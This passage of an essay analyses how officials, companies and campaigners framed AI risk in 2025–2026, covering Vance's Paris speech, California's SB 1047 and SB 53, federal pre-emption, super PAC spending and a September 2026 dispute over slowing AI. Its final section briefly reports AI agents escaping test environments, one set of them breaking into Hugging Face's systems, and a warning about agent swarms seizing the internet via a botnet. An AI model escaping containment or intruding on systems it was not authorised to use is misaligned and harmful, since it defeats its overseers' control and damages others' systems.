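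Lutnick limited the tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can demonstrate today that a model helps someone write malicious code, but the extinction frame concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so limiting tests to demonstrable risks excludes its central claim. Lutnick also complained that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised to hold AI systems to national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

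### Vance's speech in Paris

At the Paris summit, JD Vance, the American vice president, set out his government's position to foreign leaders and technology executives. The table applies the categories of framing theory to lines from Vance's *Remarks* (2025) and one line from The Washington Times (2025).

| Vance's words | Framing task | What he did with the line |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" | Replacing the subject | He set aside the earlier summit's claims without answering them |
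| "too self-conscious, too risk averse" | Diagnosis | He found the fault in how conferences respond to new technology |
| Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" | Diagnosis | He made the industry the potential victim and regulators the culprits |
| Restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" | Attack on a remedy | He borrowed the capture frame |
| AI "must remain free from ideological bias" | Amplification | He appealed to free speech |
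| "It will never replace human beings" | Denial of a problem | He answered fears about jobs with a forecast |
| "It will be won by building" | Remedy | He called for power plants and chip factories |

In his speech, Vance kept some of his opponents' vocabulary but changed what it referred to. He described the danger as one that regulation might kill AI, rather than that AI might kill people, as in the extinction frame. He also used "bias" to mean political slant, whereas researchers in the ethics camp use it for systems that treat some groups worse than others.

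Vance warned that hostile foreign governments had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He also warned against letting the industry be run by "massive players" who might use AI to control people's thoughts, as Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported. In both warnings, the danger comes from who controls AI rather than from the technology itself, so the remedy is to keep it in the right hands.

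Vance also made one concession, saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). This is an example of what Ibarra and Kitsuse call sympathetic counter-rhetoric, and it left his government free to keep testing models for weapons risks, as CAISI did.

The French hosts had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name before Vance arrived, and President Macron was also there to promote investment. Even so, R Street Institute's supportive *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* claimed that Vance had "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. Vance did add a threat. He told foreign governments that the United States "cannot and will not accept" tighter controls on its technology companies, which carried weight only because he was the US vice president.

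### America's AI Action Plan

Five months later, the administration turned the speech into policy. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opens with a quotation from President Trump, who calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The title contains a diagnosis (the country is in a race) and a remedy (to win it). The introduction, quoted in The Hill, adds the motivation by amplifying a national story that nearly every American knows and likes: "Just like we won the space race", the United States and its allies must win this one.

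According to the introduction, the lead matters because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The same sentence on the government's website for the *AI Action Plan* uses the gentler word "security" instead of "military".

The policies in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, fall into three groups, on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Officials blame "bureaucratic red tape" for holding companies back. They also accuse President Biden's executive order on AI of having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and so blame it for rules that might have followed it. They list "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" among the reasons why hospitals and other large organisations adopt AI slowly. Officials treat this distrust as an obstacle and propose a "try-first" culture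 to overcome it, whereas someone who holds the present-harms frame would treat a hospital's distrust as a warning about the product.

The Trump administration treats environmental rules in the same way. People who live near a planned data centre may worry about its power and water use, but the administration plans to exempt such projects from some environmental reviews and speed up permits. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) described the environmental consequences as "sidelined".

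Other parts of the plan do not fit neatly into a division between builders and regulators. Vance had told the Paris audience that AI would not replace human beings, yet the plan includes money for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI and a research hub to track the effects. Officials also propose new tools to help courts detect deepfake evidence. They concede that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this makes a system's behaviour hard to predict.

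That last admission is a premise of the extinction frame, but the administration concluded from it that the armed forces can't fully use systems they can't predict. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces an output), control, and resistance to attack. Researchers who fear extinction want much the same work, though the agreement would probably end if the research showed that a powerful system was unsafe to build at all.

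The plan's main weakness is inconsistency. Vance had attacked governments that police opinion, but his colleagues proposed that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems it judges to be "free from top-down ideological bias". They also wanted to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the national framework for managing AI risk. A supporter can answer that a buyer may specify what it buys and that the framework is voluntary, but a developer who wants federal contracts still has a strong reason to find out which opinions officials consider biased.

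### The case for the race frame and the objections to it

In its strongest form, the race frame does not require anyone to deny that AI is dangerous. Suppose a rival country will keep building whatever the United States does. Slowing down then increases the chance that the United States falls behind by some amount *q*, at a cost *L*. It also reduces the chance of a catastrophe by some amount *p*, and a catastrophe would cost *D*. Racing is the better choice when

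*qL* > *pD*.

Supporters of the race frame think *L* is very large, because the leading country gains military power and sets the standards others must follow, and because an authoritarian one would use AI for surveillance and censorship. They think *p* is small, because the rival would take the same risks anyway. Someone who fears extinction could accept all of this and still prefer the more careful country to lead. The Hill reported that observers outside the administration generally agreed the race was intense and important, and quoted the investment firm Wedbush Securities comparing it to an arms race.

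The first two objections concern the sizes of *L* and *D*. Lomasky (2025), in *America's AI Race*, grants that being first has clear advantages but denies that AI is "a winner-take-all scenario like the space race". If followers can catch up or prosper in second place, *L* is smaller than the slogans suggest. China's promotion of open-source AI, which anyone can download, also makes a lasting monopoly less likely. People who fear extinction object to the other side of the inequality, because for them *D* includes everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Even a small *p* could then outweigh the loss of a lead.

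A more basic objection is that the rival's behaviour isn't fixed. If each country would slow down provided the other did, a verifiable agreement would reduce *q* for both. Talk of a race makes such an agreement harder, because each government can cite the other's speeches as proof that restraint would be foolish. Wang argues that fear of extinction feeds this cycle by making a Chinese victory seem more frightening, although rising tension between the two countries may itself add to the danger. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a Philippine Daily Inquirer opinion article from Beijing, describes scientists and officials from both countries nodding gravely at Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in Shanghai before the world went back to "fierce competition".

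The space race also had a clear end point, but officials have not said what event would count as winning the AI race. They would therefore never have to admit that the country could be more cautious without risking defeat. Even if the race argument is sound, it applies only to rules that slow down the most capable systems. A law against deepfake pornography does not reduce a country's lead over China, and the administration implicitly accepts this by supporting such a law.

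American companies quickly repeated the frame. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the chief executive of the software company Box praised the plan's "clear" mission "to win the AI race". The White House chose which endorsements to print, so the collection isn't evidence of how many executives agree. Praising a government in its own vocabulary takes little effort, and may be profitable when the government is offering permits, contracts and help with exports.

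### Simplification in Europe and "AI" in China

European officials moved towards part of the race frame's diagnosis without adopting the whole frame. At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the EU's AI Act and promised to cut red tape. The Fortune headline, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), combined her promise with Vance's remarks, as if he had made it.

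The Commission calls its policy "simplification", a name that makes it difficult to oppose. In practice, the policy has mostly changed when rules take effect. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Europeans will therefore wait longer for some protections against the harms that the ethics camp emphasises, though they will soon be protected against some more widely recognised harms. Unlike the American administration, European officials kept the original law and its account of AI as a source of risk.

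Chinese officials describe AI mainly as a matter of development and equal access. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, they called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. The Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) notes that they also promote open-source AI on the grounds that accessibility will spread the benefits worldwide. This framing counters American export controls by blaming the country that restricts access. It also suits China because its companies are trying to win users abroad. English distinguishes "safety" from "security", but the Chinese word *anquan* means both, so a translator could render the British institute's old and new names in the same way.

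The United States and China disagreed even about what to call their talks. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, as Axios and Reuters reported, claimed that both sides had agreed on the term. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the other name. Days later, Trump used "Super Intelligence" again in the title of a voluntary accord with American AI companies. The American name presupposes that machines more capable than people are coming and are the proper subject of the talks, while the Chinese name leaves room for ordinary products, trade and access to chips. Each government can cite its preferred name when arguing over the agenda, though neither name shows what the negotiators will discuss.

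### What a government can do that a movement cannot

A campaign group that dislikes the word "safety" can publish an essay about it, but a minister can rename a government institute, and everyone who deals with the institute then has to use the new word or explain why not. The institute also has staff and a budget to work on the problem as the minister defines it. When Kyle decided that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, he did not have to refute the researchers who studied it, but they lost a possible employer and a route to the government's attention.

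Governments also decide what a meeting is about and who attends. Advocates of the extinction frame benefited from this at Bletchley, where the host put extreme risks at the top of the agenda, but lost that advantage in Paris. Governments make similar choices about roles in public consultations. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) draw on their experience as researchers invited to take part in consultations in Britain and Canada, and describe the experts' position as "often-ambivalent". An expert who accepts an invitation may improve a policy, but also lends credibility to a question someone else wrote.

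The choice of problem determines who counts as an expert. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that official frameworks usually leave risk management to developers and deployers, and that many policies focus on testing models. If the danger lies in the model, the experts are engineers, most of whom work for AI companies. If it lies in how a hospital or welfare office uses the model, nurses, caseworkers and patients have relevant knowledge that engineers lack. By this measure, the renamed institutes changed less than their critics or supporters claimed, because staff mainly tested models under both sets of names.

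Chatham House argues that framing affects whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as part of a bigger threat that needs an exceptional response. Activists can call an incident a crisis, as many did after the Hugging Face break-in, but only a government can respond by creating an office with emergency powers.

Official frames, unlike a movement's, are vulnerable to changes in who holds office. Harris's definition of safety lost its official standing when her party lost the White House. In Britain, according to Hersey, sovereignty had replaced safety as the government's stated priority by March 2026. That July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the institute into an AI Taskforce that reports to him. The consultancy Verdantix, describing the move in *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, still called the body the AI Safety Institute 17 months after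 Kyle had renamed it.

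## Letters, testimony and advertisements in fights over legislation

People write letters about a bill to win a vote or a signature, so the letters show which descriptions of AI risk the writers expected to persuade a particular reader. SB 1047, a California bill that the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, prompted many such letters. The Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

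### The danger that SB 1047 named

One of the bill's three sponsors, as a California State Assembly committee analysis records, was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Yet legislators did not mention extinction in the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). They warned of "novel threats to public safety and security", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and defined a "critical harm" as any of the following:

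- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The third item comes closest to describing AI risk as a risk of extinction, but it concerns harm limited enough for a court to measure in deaths and dollars.

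The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down, publish a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill did not cover bias, and Wang contrasts it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem. A model could therefore count as safe under either document and unsafe under the other.

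The bill's most eminent supporters mainly offered reassurance. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and listed requirements it left out, including licences and permission to train a model. They complained that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and the four professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This reply is weak because companies would have to pay for audits even if the danger were imaginary.

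Anthropic at first wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. After legislators adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was "not certain of this". It thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. It also thought the bill had drawn so much opposition partly because its supporters were slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

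### The dangers that opponents named

Few of the organised opponents claimed that AI was harmless. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) endorsed the goal of safe AI but predicted that the bill would "undermine America's global leadership in AI". Ibarra and Kitsuse called this kind of argument sympathetic counter-rhetoric, and it let opponents say that the real danger lay elsewhere.

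The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) described the bill itself, California's SB 1047, as the danger. It argued that start-ups would have to pay for lawyers whom large companies already employed, and that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up". It put the benefits to California at "essentially nil", partly because making a bioweapon is already a crime. But that law applies to the person who makes the weapon, not to the care a developer takes beforehand, which SB 1047 covered. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that the firm owned a stake in OpenAI, one of the large developers the bill was aimed at.

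The final text resolves at least one of the firm's complaints, that the bill would cover start-ups that fine-tune a large model (train it further for their own purposes) however little they spent. Legislators added a spending minimum of $10 million. Another claim was false from the start. In a letter organised by Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Lovely called this flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*, a defence of the bill. The bill's penalty was for perjury, which requires a knowing falsehood, as Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded in its own letter.

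OpenAI (2024) accepted that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and cited the seriousness of this threat as a reason to oppose the bill. It argued that national security is a federal responsibility, so California should not legislate on it. It wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" and offered to work with states on narrower issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

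Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, used the present-harms frame in a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, and asked the legislature to set it aside for further study. Researchers in the ethics camp had used the same contrast to demand more regulation of AI companies, whereas Lofgren used it to argue for setting aside a bill that regulated them. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added a version of the capture argument, warning that if only a few large companies had to comply, they might influence the regulators.

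Unlike supporters of a bill, who have to agree on its text, opponents can disagree about AI and still ask for the same veto. In *Open Letter*, 228 researchers, founders and investors asked Newsom to veto the bill, and many added their own messages. One called AI "overblown marketing", while another expected strong AI to help solve humanity's problems. Several objected to "regulatory capture", and one asked, "Who would you rather win, China or America?"

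### The reasons in Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener about the danger. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve". He also rejected the strongest version of OpenAI's argument, saying that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that depended on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

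If small models are also dangerous, the legislature could have widened the bill. Newsom's argument therefore makes more sense as a preference for regulating uses of AI rather than models, which was closer to Lofgren's position. He also repeated her phrase about guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety". He may have taken it from her, but it could also be a stock phrase. When Howard Lutnick referred to "demonstrable risks" in 2025, he included biological and chemical weapons, whereas Lofgren had written that there was little evidence of harm from AI-made weapons. Officials have applied the word "demonstrable" to whichever risks they already take seriously, though it sounds like a standard of evidence.

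In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) credited the firm with "a winning crusade" against SB 1047. But Newsom's veto doesn't show that the firm's arguments persuaded him. He may have cared most about keeping AI companies in California, since he boasted near the start of his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading ones. He may also have listened to Lofgren and the seven other House Democrats who wrote to him in August. Governors also write veto messages to persuade people, so his stated reasons may not be why he vetoed the bill.

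### Why SB 53 passed

A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The table compares the two.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Publish a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent such harm | Publish a safety protocol and follow it |
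| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The description of the danger hardly changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. In its analysis of SB 53, a California State Assembly committee warned that a model could help "design the next pandemic" or become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure. The final law lists a model evading its developer's control among the dangers, which is closer to describing AI as an extinction risk than anything in SB 1047's findings. A milder description of the risk therefore doesn't explain why SB 53 succeeded.

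SB 53 changed the remedy from preventing harm to disclosing plans and incidents. This change probably mattered most, because opponents had attacked the duties it dropped. Anthropic moved from its hedged letter to an endorsement, and OpenAI moved from opposition to saying that it could accept the law. But SB 53 is incomplete by the standard Anthropic set in 2024, when it warned that transparency alone would let a company declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

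Circumstances had also changed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended greater transparency, which gave him a reason to sign a bill built around it. Congress had still not regulated the most capable models, which met his condition for acting alone. Because these changes coincided with the weaker duties, comparing the two bills can't show how much each contributed. Better timing alone probably would not have saved SB 1047 with its audits and shutdown rule intact.

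### Patchwork, children and states' rights

"Patchwork", the word OpenAI used in 2024, became the main slogan for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2026 Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation" and harm American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

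Critics who call state AI laws a "patchwork" object that the laws differ, so they can oppose all of them without saying which protections should go. A company that operates nationally does have to check its product against many sets of rules, but a strict national law would remove the differences as thoroughly as a lax one. Asking critics which national law they would accept would help show whether they object to the variety of the state laws or to their strictness.

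In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years. Opponents of this pre-emption framed the issue as one of child protection and states' rights, which appealed to both Republicans and Democrats. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the move to delete the provision, arguing that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens before it had passed its own protections for children online. She could make this case without taking a position on whether AI might escape human control. The Senate voted 99–1 to delete the provision, but that margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, its chief sponsor, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail.

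Quinlan's (2025) *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* reported that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. That attempt also failed. In March 2026 they tried to use the child-safety frame themselves. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described a plan to attach pre-emption to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract votes from both parties.

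President Trump had meanwhile tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. His March 2026 framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* pointed out that it did not override any state law. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the administration.

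People's views on states' rights often depend on the law in question. In their 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo recalled vigorously defending California's privacy and clean-air rules from federal pre-emption, but thought the state should defer to Congress on SB 1047.

In June 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the first serious bargain. Their 269-page draft would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop AI, while leaving states free to regulate its use. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft used SB 53's thresholds for catastrophe but added the audits that California had dropped.

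Critics objected to the bipartisan draft for different reasons. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while unions and consumer advocates objected to its three-year freeze on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) framed the freeze in its headline as a matter of everyday harms, although states would have kept their powers over the use of AI, which include many consumer protections.

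As of November 29, 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, but only in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state protections for minors. Democrats were due to take control of the House in January, and Trahan was rewriting the bill around "floor preemption", which would set a national minimum but let states keep stricter laws. Companies would therefore still face different rules in states that went beyond the minimum.

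### What the political advertisements talked about

Both sides also spent heavily, through super PACs, on the elections that would decide who wrote the federal law. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, which campaigned for a single, lighter national framework, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed federal filings. Public First, which supports stricter rules, had raised $80 million through its main committee, half of it from Anthropic.

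Public First spent over $63 million on the elections by its own count, more than Leading the Future, which spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both networks depended on rich donors rather than a large membership.

In December 2025 Leading the Future (2025) announced its first two advertisements in a press release about a "consistent national regulatory framework", jobs and the protection of "users, families, and communities". Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the Texas advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican, did not mention AI directly, but called him a "Trump conservative" and praised investment in American technology in the race to beat China. The group's strategists made the case for a national framework only to journalists and politicians, and appealed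 to primary voters by invoking competition with China and Trump's name.

The advertisement's sponsors had good reason to avoid mentioning AI regulation. Gold cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if companies developed the technology more slowly. Because the advertisement didn't raise the subject, a victory for Gober couldn't show that voters supported lighter regulation of AI.

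The other advertisement targeted Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, and he lost the primary in June 2026. His defeat showed other politicians that regulating AI could make them a target. But more AI-related money was spent for him than against him, so spending alone can't explain the result. The winning side also lost support over his defeat. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million.

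### The November 2026 results

The table shows how some of the candidates fared. The published totals for Darline Graham's race differ, partly because more than one committee supported her.

| Candidate | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California (House) | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Democrat, Colorado (House) | Support from Public First | Won |
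| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida (House) | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future | Won |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida (governor) | Over $2 million from Leading the Future | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina (Senate) | $4.1 million to $4.8 million from Leading the Future and a linked group | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana (House) | Support from Leading the Future; a critical group, Guardrails Alliance, opposed him | Lost |

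Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. When NDTV Profit published its report, 41 had won and two races were still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cited a report in WIRED. A group that gives money to candidates who are going to win anyway may gain access to them, but its success rate doesn't measure the appeal of its message.

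Both networks had also largely withdrawn by the autumn. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which HR NEWS (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

Several Democrats won after campaigning against data centres or technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treated their victories as a warning to politicians allied with the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats did well across the country on election night, including where other issues could have decided the race, so some of these candidates would probably have won without mentioning AI. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia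 combined several frames by attacking "tech titans" who build bunkers and warn that their own products could cause human extinction.

Winning candidates did not always adopt their donors' framing of AI. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, said that AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids".

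After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block it. But the same rule makes it hard to pass a federal law overriding state laws, and while Congress is deadlocked, the patchwork of state laws that the group opposes stays in force.

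## A case followed closely: the dispute over slowing AI in September 2026

Two months before the November elections, a researcher's resignation started a public argument about whether to slow AI down. Within a week, the heads of the leading developers, the president and several members of Congress had joined in. Most of them made their case in dated posts, essays and interviews, so it is unusually easy to follow who answered whom.

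In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic said its own models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the phase of training that gives a model its general knowledge. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

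The Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat and by Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said his posts had reached more than 100 million people. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million views, a different measure because one person can view a post several times.

Coxon described the problem as a risk of extinction, but he included much of what the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had left out. He blamed two companies by name and attributed their conduct to competition. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he also urged his fellow researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested that rival labs might have to agree on a slower pace or temporarily ban some kinds of progress.

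He expected people to dismiss the warning as advertising, and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". His circumstances supported that claim. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. But he also said, as Mint reported, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly therefore depended partly on what he expected competition to make them do later.

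Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Opponents can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled more easily than a senior colleague who agrees with him and stays.

Politicians also spoke up that week. On Wednesday Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On Thursday Barack Obama told Democrats at a fundraiser that AI should move to the centre of their agenda. On Friday Hillary Clinton called AI "too dangerous" for partisan paralysis, according to the L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

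### Dario Amodei's proposal

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

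The L.A. Times wrote that Coxon's message had prompted Amodei's essay. Amodei did not list it among his reasons. Sam Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published, but developers were already discussing the idea.

Amodei wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and he warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Finally, he asked democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

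Amodei's framing was easier for other executives to accept than Coxon's, because he blamed commercial incentives without calling any rival irresponsible. He urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which was also a reply to people who blamed the break-in on one company's failings. He said that pacing did not mean halting, and that the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because models at the time were too weak to learn much from.

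He also argued for slowing down in terms of the race with China. He promised that coordinated pacing need not mean losing the United States' lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted restrictions on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft of models. An official who cared only about beating China could support much of this.

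Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and said that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address the incident that worried Amodei, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

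### The replies from Trump and his allies

In the week of Coxon's resignation, before President Trump had posted about the issue, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes Trump as adding his own political grievances to this account.

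Trump first responded on September 13, while visiting Ireland. He blamed unnamed negative forces for stirring up fears of things that would never happen, according to 凤凰网's *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), a Chinese article that cites The Washington Post. In a series of posts the next day, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and grouped it with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. He also telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

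Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that there were "obviously risks to AI". But he said he found it odd that so many leading companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their request to a Trojan horse, as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, answered the developers on X. The Defense Department posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction.

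The table sorts these replies into Benford and Hunt's four types of counter-frame. Trump and Sacks appear more than once because they combined types.

| Date in September | Speaker | Counter-statement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 | Sacks and his co-hosts | The alarm is a coordinated "psyop" | Attack on character |
| 13 | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | With a moratorium, "China will overlap us" | Attack on the remedy |
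| 14 | Trump | AI "destroying Humanity" is a "HOAX" | Denial |
| 14 | Trump | There is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and only China is happy about it | Attack on character |
| 14 | Trump | The only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president | Attack on the remedy |
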